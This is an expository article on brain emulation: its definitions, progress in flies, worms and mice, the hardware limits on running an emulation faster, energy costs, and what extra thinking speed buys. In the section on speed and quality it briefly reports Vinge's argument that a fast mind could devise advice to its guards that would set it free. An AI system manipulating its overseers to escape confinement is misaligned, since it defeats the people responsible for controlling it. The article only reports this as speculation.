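# Speed, reliability, fatigue and attention in emulated minds

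## What a brain emulation is and how far the work has come

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. It is also called whole brain emulation or mind uploading. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. The idea belonged mostly to science fiction until Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussions of an Oxford workshop into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*.

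Brain emulation is of interest partly because a mind run as software might escape some human limits. Human thought is slow compared with electronics and contains random errors. It flags after some hours of work, stops every night for sleep and declines with age. Which of these limits an emulated mind would keep depends a good deal on exactly what the software copies.

### Emulation and imitation

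Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which does so by reproducing the internal causes. Let x(t) be the complete state of a brain at time t, and let some rule f determine the next state from the present state and the input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Behaviour is an output that depends on the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the brain if it matches O for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its update rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

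No model could pass a strict version of that test for long, because brains are noisy and very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating a brain with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

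All this assumes that the mind depends on the computation a brain carries out, so that the same computation in another material would produce the same thinking. Whether it would also produce the same conscious experience is a separate dispute. For behaviour alone, Sandberg and Bostrom need only the weaker premise that nothing uncomputable in the brain affects what it does.

### From tissue to a running model

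The usual plan has three stages: scanning, reconstruction and simulation. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, embed it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice while people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and at how many contact points, or synapses. In the simulation, an equation describes how each neuron and synapse responds to input. The map provides only some of the values for these equations. The rest, such as how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires, have to come from recordings of living brains. The finished model also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated, to send it signals and receive its commands.

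Researchers have not settled how much biology the equations should contain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, from abstract "modules" of thought at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at their workshop, most participants expected emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. Two thought simpler, more abstract models might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to go as deep as level 8 or 9. The table gives the roadmap's estimates for running a human brain in real time.

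| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Neurons, their firing, the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
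| 10. Single molecules | Also the position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The operation counts come from multiplication. At level 6, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁶ compartments (small segments of nerve cells) with 100 chemicals in each, a thousand operations to update each quantity, and 10,000 updates per simulated second, which makes 10²⁵ operations per simulated second. The level 4 figure seems to be wrong, because 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each and a thousand steps per second make 10¹⁹, not the printed 10¹⁸. The online summary of the newer report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, also gives about 10¹⁹ for a human-scale model. A factor of ten matters little here, since going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the operation count by at least a million.

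The level also matters for fatigue. Metabolites, the small molecules that cells consume and produce as they work, first appear at level 6. If people tire because a metabolite builds up or runs short, a model at level 4 or 5 would lack the cause of tiredness and might never tire. If tiredness instead arises from the way circuits weigh effort against reward, it is already present in the pattern of firing, and any model good enough to capture the person would capture it too.

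Leaving out the chemistry could make the emulation less accurate even in the first case. Emulation at a given level relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that details below some scale make no difference to the larger dynamics. If a metabolite changes how someone thinks in the tenth hour of work, scale separation fails at level 4 for that part of the person's behaviour. The model would not tire, but it would be wrong about how the person thinks in the tenth hour, and the missing chemistry might well have other effects in the first hour.

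### What software permits

Once a brain's state is a set of numbers and its dynamics are a program, an operator can do things to it that nobody can do to living tissue. The operator can change its speed by changing the computer. The rule f is defined in simulated time, so a faster computer simulates more seconds of brain activity in each real second. The operator can also store x(t) and restart from it any number of times, which would allow many pieces of work to begin from the same rested state. Finally, the operator can alter a variable in x or a connection in f and run the model from there.

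A faithful emulation reproduces the original brain's behaviour, including its weaknesses, without deliberate changes. In an edited emulation, somebody has deliberately changed a variable or connection. A tireless emulation of a person who tires might result from editing or from an unnoticed omission, but in either case it would not be a faithful copy.

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, later made the best-known case for the advantages of running on a machine in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the microprocessors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, while optical links carry them at the speed of light. The skull limits how many neurons a brain can hold, but a computer can fill a warehouse and have far more working memory and storage. Neurons are also less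 reliable than transistors, so the brain needs several to do what one reliable component could do. Unlike microprocessors, brains tire within hours and begin to decay permanently within decades.

Bostrom is comparing hardware, and his list covers digital minds of every kind, including those not modelled on a brain. Its items do not all apply equally well to emulations. A faster host computer makes the emulation faster, at least until some other bottleneck intervenes. Brains tire and microprocessors do not, but this does not show that a brain model running on a microprocessor would not tire. A processor that stays cool can run a model of an engine that overheats. To conclude that emulations would not tire, one must also assume that tiredness is caused by the biological material and not by the processes the model copies. The claim that emulations would not decay with age needs the same assumption.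 Reliability carries over only in part, because good transistors remove the computer's own errors, but if the model's equations include synapses that fail at random, the emulation will reproduce those failures.

### The state of the field

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. As of September 2025, they found meaningful progress only in small animals. They also propose minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation. It must include nearly all the neurons (at least 90 per cent in the full report, 95 per cent in the online summary), follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell, and run at the timescale of individual spikes. It may ignore each neuron's shape and treat the neuron as a single point. The requirements do not include metabolism, so a model could meet them without any of the chemistry that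 might cause fatigue. Meeting them also does not make a model faithful, which Zanichelli and colleagues measure separately.

The largest human brain map that shows individual synapses covers about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Some simulations approach the size of a human brain, but they use simplified neurons and inferred or invented wiring, and they serve more to test computers than to copy any person's brain. Work on the mouse brain, which has some 70 million neurons, is not much further along. The largest dense map also covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

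A mouse experiment from late 2026 shows how easily the terms "simulation" and "emulation" can be confused. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*, a Chinese news report, describes how the start-up Exin connected an AI model to a living mouse for three nights to build its "digital twin". The AI predicted how the mouse would respond to a picture or sound, ran the trial, compared the response with its prediction and revised its model, 2,185 times on the third night alone. The experiment involved only one mouse and had not been peer reviewed. The twin learned from brain waves, muscle signals, movement and video, without a map of the mouse's neurons, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, however well it predicts.

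Young zebrafish are a better prospect. They have about 100,000 neurons and transparent bodies, and researchers have recorded activity across roughly 80 per cent of the brain. As of September 2025, researchers had imaged several whole fish brains under the microscope and were still correcting the traced wiring. Existing models reproduce particular abilities, such as swimming to keep up with a moving scene.

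Most of the news in 2026 was about the fruit fly. That work began with a 2024 map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, which Philip Shiu and colleagues turned into a running model. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, distinguishes what they measured from what they assumed. The wiring and synapse counts came from the map, and the chemical each synapse releases came from machine-learning predictions based on the images. Other properties, such as firing thresholds and time constants, were the same for every neuron because nobody can measure them cell by cell. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They then tested the model's predictions by activating the corresponding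 neurons in living flies, which confirmed some of the predictions but not all.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body and released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the company as calling this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", and reports that it plans to emulate a mouse next. Shiu, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report, is a senior scientist at Eon and holds equity in it. More demonstrations followed in September, after Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games.

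"We have not uploaded flies," Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Most of the game demonstrations whose source he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One fly had overlearned a single music track and made little use of what it saw. In others, a flexible trained program produced the behavior, and the connectome mattered little. His more basic objection is that the connectome records the number of synapses between two neurons but not their strength, their delay or the electrical character of the cells.

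The 2024 model is a real achievement and may be the nearest thing so far to an emulation of a whole brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls it a genuine whole-brain spiking model with highly simplified neurons. It arguably falls short of the minimum for an emulation, because its neurons all have identical properties and so don't represent distinct cell types. It also can't represent fatigue. Each model neuron gathers current, fires and resets, and no quantity in those equations changes slowly enough to carry tiredness from one hour to the next.

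A different fly map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, raises doubts about emulating only the brain. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map traces the links between the nervous system and the rest of the body and suggests that local circuits share control of behaviour. The 2008 roadmap assumed that a brain and some parts of a body would be enough. If local loops matter as much in larger animals, an emulation could need to include much of the body.

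### The worm

Sceptics usually bring up *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and forty years later nobody has convincingly emulated it. OpenWorm, an open project begun in 2011, can produce basic crawling. The simulated worm in BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, moves towards food in a realistic zigzag, but the model includes only 136 of the neurons. Its builders also chose synapse strengths by searching for values that reproduced recorded activity, which makes the model somewhat more like an imitation.

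Zanichelli and colleagues mostly blame missing data. Nobody has a recording that covers 90 per cent of the worm's neurons, and electrical measurements exist for only a few of its ion channels. If they are right, a wiring map is not enough, but better measurement could still supply the rest. I think the evidence favours this explanation over the view that emulation is impossible. However, they also expect recording from single cells to stay very incomplete in large brains. Researchers emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer from its structure what they have not yet managed to infer in a worm.

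Some of the missing detail is chemical. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release substances that act outside synapses. These include neuropeptides, signalling molecules that act over seconds to hours. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them, and the 2025 report found no worm simulation that included them. Tiredness also builds up over hours, so if a model without such slow signals ran for a simulated week and showed no fatigue, that would not show whether a faithful emulation would tire.

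## How an emulated brain could be run faster, and what limits its speed

A digital brain simulation advances in small steps of simulated time. At each step of a simple spiking model, the computer adds up the currents reaching each neuron, adjusts the neuron's voltage and checks whether it has crossed the firing threshold. If it has, the computer sends a spike to each of the neuron's targets, with a set delay before it takes effect.

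Each step of the simulation usually covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, about the time an ion channel takes to open, so one second of activity takes 10,000 steps. A computer that completes each step in 0.1 milliseconds runs the brain at human speed. If it completes each step in 0.05 milliseconds, it runs the brain at twice human speed. To reach 1,000 times human speed, it has to complete each step in 0.1 microseconds.

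Some programs jump from one spike to the next instead of calculating every step in between. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this saves little in a densely connected brain. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses and each of its partners fires once a second, a spike reaches it every 0.1 ms on average, so there is hardly any time to skip.

### The same thoughts in less time

In continuous time, the update rule for the brain's state x and its input I takes the form

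dx/dt = F(x(t), I(t)).

Now run the model at a speed-up factor of k, so that τ seconds on the clock cover t = kτ seconds of brain activity. Write y(τ) = x(kτ) for the state that the computer holds at clock time τ. Then

dy/dτ = k · F(y(τ), I(kτ)).

The k in front of F makes every process in the brain run k times as fast, and I(kτ) means that the input also arrives k times as fast. Under those two conditions, y passes through the same states as x in the same order.

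The stepwise version is even simpler, because the rule does not depend on how long the calculation takes. An operator could stop the machine for a week between two steps and the next state would be the same. The same holds for a noisy model, because it draws its random numbers once per simulated step, however long that step takes to compute.

An emulated person could not detect the speed-up from the inside, because all the processes that produce their sense of duration would have sped up together. Their input would speed up equally, including any clock on the wall of a simulated room. This establishes what the emulation would do, including what it would report about the passage of time, but not whether its conscious experience would be the same.

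Subjective time depends on the brain's own activity, so an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience almost 17 minutes in one second of clock time. Someone who can concentrate for 20 minutes would, as an emulation at that speed, concentrate for 1.2 seconds of clock time. An eight-hour working day would last 28.8 seconds, and a year would pass in under nine hours. The person would still lose concentration after 20 subjective minutes and be just as tired at the end of the day. Speed alone would let the emulation finish its work sooner, but wouldn't increase how much it could do before it needed a rest.

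### Speeding up only some parts

If an operator speeds up the neurons but not the connections between them, F has changed and the argument no longer holds. Learning would probably suffer early, because many synapses strengthen when their signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weaken when it arrives just after, and differences of less than 5 ms matter. For example, if a signal takes 8 ms to travel along a nerve fibre and the receiving neuron fires at 10 ms because of other inputs, the signal arrives 2 ms early and the synapse grows stronger. If the cells respond twice as fast but the fibre is unchanged, the neuron fires at 5 ms, the signal arrives 3 ms late, and the same experience weakens the synapse instead.

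Rhythms are vulnerable for a similar reason. Many arise when excitatory neurons drive inhibitory ones, which silence the excitatory neurons until the inhibition wears off. The period depends on signal delays and on how long the inhibition lasts. If only one of these gets shorter, the rhythm may change its frequency relative to the rest of the brain, or stop.

Speeding up the neurons but not the slower chemistry would cause stranger mismatches. Sandberg and Bostrom note that changes in gene expression take minutes to hours, drive the daily body clock, and are needed for lasting changes in synapses. If the neurons ran 1,000 times faster while gene expression kept its ordinary pace, one cycle of the body clock would take 1,000 subjective days. A memory that needed an hour of gene expression to stabilize would take about six subjective weeks.

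In software this kind of mismatch is easy to avoid, because all the equations can share one simulated clock. It is more likely where part of the system runs at its own pace, such as a robot body or an analogue circuit with fixed electrical properties. Even a simulated body and room have to speed up with the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that realistic touch may need thousands of updates a second, which becomes millions if the brain runs 1,000 times faster. They estimate that a convincing environment needs several hundred trillion operations a second at human speed. That figure also grows a thousandfold, but it remains a tiny share of the total because the computation for the brain grows by the same factor.

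Some partial speed-ups may do no harm, because some slow processes may make no difference to an hour's thinking. But researchers would have to find out which processes these are, and the scaling argument would not help them do so.

### Speeds reached so far

Much of the evidence on speed comes from a single test model. Published in 2014, it represents all the neurons and synapses under one square millimetre of cortex, roughly 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. At first, a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) traces how engineers then competed to run the model faster. The paper uses the "real-time factor", which is clock time divided by simulated time, the inverse of the speed-up factor.

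*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) describes the first run at human speed. It used SpiNNaker, a machine made of many small low-power processors, and ran for 12 hours at a time. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) then reported a run faster than human speed on conventional hardware. The table gives the main results for the microcircuit and two much larger models.

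| Model | Hardware | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Microcircuit, 2018 | 12 conventional computing nodes | 0.4 |
| Microcircuit, 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 |
| Microcircuit, Kurth and colleagues | 2 conventional nodes with 128 cores each | 1.9 |
| Microcircuit, 2023 | One consumer graphics card | 3.7 |
| Microcircuit, 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 20 |
| Microcircuit, scaled down | BrainScaleS, one analogue wafer | 10,000 |
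| Mouse cortex, 2025 (9 million neurons) | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | At least 0.03 |
| Human scale, 2026 (86 billion neurons) | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

The best result for the full microcircuit is 20 times human speed. BrainScaleS is far faster because each model neuron has its own electronic circuit, whose voltage physically follows the neuron's equation 10,000 times as fast as a real neuron, with no steps to calculate. But the wafer has only 43 million synapse circuits, far too few for the full network. Its users had to shrink the model, combine several neuron circuits to give one neuron enough inputs, and replace the original type of synapse. The result shows how fast analogue components can run when everything fits on one wafer. An emulated brain would need a great many wafers, and signals would have to travel between them fast enough to match the sped-up neurons.

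Even the full microcircuit model leaves out most of what an emulation needs. It treats each neuron as a simple point, represents the rest of the brain only as a steady current or random spikes, and does not learn. Senk and colleagues expect that adding slow processes such as learning will make simulations take longer than these results suggest.

Some of the fast runs also use a shortcut that an emulation could not. The microcircuit's connections are drawn at random to match average statistics, so a program can recreate each one from a random seed when needed instead of storing it. An emulation's synapses must match a particular person's and change as that person learns, so the computer has to store and fetch them. Sandberg and Bostrom raised the same objection to a 2005 run with 100 billion neurons, which recreated its connections and still took 50 days to simulate one second.

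The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, has much more biological detail. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the conference paper listed by the University of Electro-Communications (2025), a partner in the project. GeekWire reports that each neuron consists of hundreds of compartments and that each simulated second took no more than 32 seconds to compute. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* says the model tracks ion flow and voltage in each compartment, with the cortex at rest. The model includes only the cortex, so it leaves out most of the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons. An unsigned web article, *Fugaku Supercomputer Powers Detailed Mouse Brain Simulation*, says the model also lacks learning, neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond) and detailed input from the senses.

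A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, nearly 4,000 times as many as the mouse model. If the work grows in proportion to the number of synapses, simulating a human brain in the same detail at human speed would take roughly 120,000 machines like Fugaku.

Human-scale runs have used much simpler neurons. RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, simulated 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses on its Fugaku supercomputer. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to set the amount of grey matter in each small block of the brain and the likely links between blocks. The individual synapses are random and never change. The main calculation took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not state how long a period of brain activity it covered. The run shows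 that a network of human size fits on an existing machine, but not how fast an emulation would run there.

### Fast chips and slow brains

Bostrom compares neurons, which fire 200 times a second, with chips, which run at two billion cycles a second. This ratio suggests a speed-up of ten million, but a whole simulated brain is much slower than its components.

A neuron may fire at most 200 times a second, but the exact timing of each spike matters, so the simulation needs 10,000 steps per simulated second to capture it. At human speed, a two-gigahertz processor has 200,000 cycles for each step. If the simulation ran 200,000 times faster than that, the processor would have only one cycle per step, enough for perhaps a single addition.

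The rest comes from the amount of work in each step. SpiNNaker's processors run at 200 million cycles a second, a million times the neuron's top firing rate, but the machine simulates the microcircuit no faster than human speed. Each processor simulates many neurons, has to deliver their spikes to thousands of synapses, and spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The LineShine nodes that Feng and colleagues used could in theory perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, but the brain simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶, about 1 per cent of that.

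### Work that more processors cannot share

The obvious remedy is to use more processors. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out what limits this. If a share s of a calculation has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n processors, the whole calculation runs faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

S stays below 1/s however large n becomes. If one thousandth of the work has to run in sequence, a billion processors cannot finish the calculation more than 1,000 times as fast as one processor would.

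Brain emulation suits parallel computing because all the neurons can update at once. Between steps, however, the processors have to exchange spikes and wait for one another. If each step simulates 0.1 ms of brain activity and this exchange and waiting take a fixed time w, the speed-up factor cannot exceed 0.1 ms divided by w, no matter how quickly the processors do everything else.

Senk and colleagues give measured values for these waits. One graphics-card program issues four separate commands per step, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start, so the total of 10 microseconds caps the factor at about 10. An older network link between computers takes 5 microseconds to deliver a message, which would cap the factor at 20 if every step waited for one message. A modern link takes 0.5 microseconds, which would raise the cap to 200. From past trends, Senk and colleagues judge that it will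 be hard to reach even a factor of 10 for the microcircuit on conventional processors without better algorithms. They think specialised chips could plausibly reach 100 with newer manufacturing and a network fast enough for them.

Feng and colleagues ran tests at human scale on the LineShine computer. Increasing the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 gave 94 per cent of the ideal fourfold gain in speed. With a model of half a brain, an eightfold increase in nodes gave a speed-up of only about 5.7, or 71 per cent of the ideal, because the processors ran out of calculation to do while they waited for messages. In other tests, the researchers enlarged the model along with the machine, from 144 nodes to 18,432, and the calculation took nearly the same time throughout.

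### Signal delay

Signals between distant parts of the brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so an emulation does not have to deliver the messages that represent them by the next time step. In the LineShine simulation the average delay was 76 steps, and the program used that time to bundle messages and send them while other work continued. Some delays lasted only one step, however, and the program had to send those messages immediately.

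As the speed-up factor rises, the slack shrinks. A biological delay of d seconds leaves the hardware d/k seconds to deliver the message, and no signal travels faster than light. Over a distance L, the factor therefore cannot exceed

k = d · c / L,

where c is the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. Consider a signal that takes 10 ms in the brain and has to cross a machine 30 metres wide. Light needs 0.1 microseconds for 30 metres, so the factor cannot exceed 100,000. For a factor of a million, the same two parts of the brain must be within 3 metres of each other.

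Neurons that affect each other within one time step have to be simulated on hardware that is close together. At a million times biological speed, a 0.1 ms step takes a tenth of a nanosecond, and light travels only 3 cm in that time. At 1,000 times, it travels 30 metres. The practical limits are shorter, since signals in optical fibre move at about two thirds of the speed of light and every switch adds a delay.

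The best layout would probably copy the brain's, with closely linked neurons on neighbouring circuits and long distances only where the brain has long delays. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second. A machine with the brain's size and layout could run about 2.5 million times as fast as the brain before those signals had to travel faster than light. If the machine were 100 times as wide, the limit would be 25,000 times. These limits are set by physics, and delays in present computers keep the speed far lower.

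### Energy and heat

If each synaptic event (one spike acting on one synapse) takes a fixed amount of energy, emulating a subjective day takes the same energy at any speed. A faster emulation uses that energy in less time, so its power supply and cooling must grow with the speed-up factor.

In the studies that Senk and colleagues compare, the energy used per event fell from about 10 microjoules in 2018 to 0.048 microjoules with neuroAIx, and BrainScaleS uses at most 0.012 microjoules. The brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules, tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of times less than BrainScaleS. If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses and each is active once a second, roughly the rate in the microcircuit, the power needed would be:

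| Energy per event | Human speed | Factor of 1,000 | Factor of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuroAIx | 4.8 megawatts | 4.8 gigawatts | 4.8 terawatts |
| BrainScaleS (upper limit) | 1.2 megawatts | 1.2 gigawatts | 1.2 terawatts |
| Living brain | 2–76 watts | 2–76 kilowatts | 2–76 megawatts |

With neuroAIx's efficiency, running a single mind at 1,000 times biological speed would take the output of several large nuclear reactors. Running it at a million times would take more electricity than the whole world uses now. With the brain's own efficiency, 1,000 times biological speed would need no more power than a few racks of modern computers. Energy therefore looks like the hardest physical limit at present, but it is also the one where the brain shows that far more efficient hardware is possible.

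High speed requires a compact machine because signals take time to cross it, but a compact machine is difficult to cool. Once signal delay limits the machine's size, doubling the speed doubles the heat and halves the maximum width. The outer surface shrinks to a quarter, so each square centimetre has to shed eight times as much heat. Cooling pipes through the interior help, but they take up room and push the circuits further apart.

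In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future economy of brain emulations, or "ems", where coolant pipes fill about half the volume of the cities. He expects ems to run on reversible hardware, which saves energy by avoiding the erasure of information. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and reversible circuits can in principle go below that. Hanson thinks ems would use much less energy than a human brain running at the same speed. Nobody has built reversible hardware at anything like this scale. Reversible circuits also waste more energy the faster they switch, so the saving would shrink as the emulation sped up.

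### What speed would cost

Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulation is probably proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Running an emulation twice as fast takes twice the computation per second, which means renting twice as much hardware if the work divides well among processors. An hour of subjective time would then cost the same at any speed in that range. Hanson expects emulations to typically run at a thousand times human speed.

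Measurements support this over a much narrower range than Hanson's, which covers a factor of a trillion. On LineShine, a simulation of a quarter of a brain ran at 90 per cent of the ideal speed after a sixteenfold increase in nodes, so the cost per simulated second rose by about a tenth. In the half-brain test, efficiency fell to 71 per cent and the cost rose by about 40 per cent. A thousandfold speed-up seems compatible with physics, given specialised hardware far more efficient than today's. A millionfold speed-up would require close to brain-like efficiency in a machine a few metres across, and there is no clear reason to expect the cost to stay proportional to speed up to that point.

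At the slow end memory becomes the problem. In Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, the researcher Katja Grace explains the reasoning behind Hanson's lower limit. An emulation at half speed needs half as much computation per second, but it needs just as much memory, because the computer still has to hold the whole brain. The cost of running it for an hour of clock time is therefore roughly

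cost = a · k + m,

where a is the price of the computation at human speed and m is the price of the memory. While a · k is much larger than m, halving the speed nearly halves the bill. Once k falls below m/a, most of the bill is for memory and slowing down further saves very little.

Hanson used 2015 estimates of the brain's memory and computation to put this point between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle estimate, an emulation started at the beginning of the universe would have lived about a year and four months by now. The range is wide because little is known about either quantity, and the estimates also assume that the prices of memory and computation keep falling together. An owner who wanted to spend even less could move the emulation to cheaper storage and stop running it for a while.

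## What a faster mind gains from more thinking time

Doubling an emulation's speed doubles the subjective time it has before a fixed deadline. How much this helps depends on whether lack of time was limiting the work. Extra hours do little for someone who lacks the ability to solve the problem or is waiting for laboratory results.

### Speed and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The second kind need not be quicker than a person at anything else. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives the gap between humans and other animals as his analogy. A faster computer gives an emulation only speed. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers likewise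 does not count an increase in speed as an increase in intelligence unless something else relevant changes too.

Speed alone could still achieve a great deal. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom, who imagines an emulation at 10,000 times human speed that reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. These times are plausible, since three seconds would give the emulation more than eight hours to read and a four-hour afternoon would give it about four and a half years to write. Bostrom also says that a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, but this is too long, because a cup falls a metre in about 0.45 seconds, or 75 subjective minutes.

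In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge is less impressed by speed and calls fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight even after a thousand subjective years, though he allows that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired it first.

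The dog example gives good reason to doubt that speed can make up for every missing ability. But a dog cannot study how dogs think, whereas an emulated neuroscientist could spend subjective centuries working out how to improve her own brain. If she succeeded, her speed would have led to a better quality of thinking. Bostrom argues more generally that the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. This applies to a fast human mind only if people are clever enough to find such improvements, and nobody knows whether they are.

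Vinge thought that even a weakly superhuman mind would be hard to confine. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it could spend years of its own time devising advice that would incidentally set it free. He also guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, each of which would be about 19,000 subjective years at that speed.

Much smaller differences in speed may matter too. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind running 10 per cent faster than another gains more than an extra month every year. He argues that it would outcompete any mind with the same skills and resources. However, a modest difference in skill could easily outweigh an extra month. The lead also grows only in proportion to time, so that after ten years the faster mind has had eleven years of thought, unless its early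 results help it to find later ones.

One fast mind also has an advantage over many slow ones. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner if the pages loaded fast enough, while ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Groups have the advantage when the work needs varied knowledge and approaches.

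### A model of thinking against the clock

Psychologists often model a decision as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. For a choice between two options, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, give the equation

Z(t) = δt + αB(t).

Here Z is the balance of evidence after t seconds of thought, with positive values favouring the better option. δ is the average evidence gained per second. B is a random walk whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of t, and α sets the size of the noise.

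Suppose the thinker has to answer at time T and picks the better option whenever Z is above zero. The average evidence by then is δT and the typical error is α√T, so the separation of signal from noise is

d = δT / (α√T) = (δ/α)√T.

If the errors follow a bell curve, d determines how often the answer is right. A value of 0.71 gives 76 per cent correct.

If the thinker runs at four times human speed with the same real-time deadline, T becomes four times as long in subjective time, d doubles to 1.41, and the score rises to 92 per cent. At 16 times human speed, the score would rise to 99.8 per cent. Each further gain in accuracy needs a larger gain in speed, but random error almost disappears.

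This result assumes that the noise is inside the mind, for example because neurons fire unreliably, and that each extra second of thought brings new errors that can cancel the old ones. The noise may instead be in data that arrive at a fixed rate in real time. A radar operator looking for a faint echo gets the same number of equally noisy sweeps before the deadline however fast she thinks, so she still scores 76 per cent.

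Many tasks have noise of both kinds. A fast mind can go over the same data repeatedly, which averages out its own mistakes but not the errors in the data. With a speed-up factor of k and T now in clock time, the separation becomes

d = δ√T / √(α_data² + α_mind²/k).

If the two kinds of noise are equally large and the score at human speed is 76 per cent, a fourfold speedup raises the score to 81 per cent, and no speedup raises it above 84 per cent.

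Someone who misunderstands a problem gathers evidence that, on average, favours the wrong answer, so δ is negative and the score starts below half. Extra thinking time reduces random error, which makes this person more consistently wrong. With four times the thinking time, a score of 24 per cent falls to 8 per cent.

### What chess players gain from extra time

Chess is a convenient test because researchers can vary the time limit and a computer program can grade each move. A player with five seconds per move who ran 24 times faster would have 120 subjective seconds. In 1988, Calderwood and colleagues compared human players at almost exactly those two paces. According to *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023), masters played about as well at five seconds as at 120, while class B players, well below master level, played worse at five seconds. A 24-fold speed-up would therefore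 have improved those masters' play only a little.

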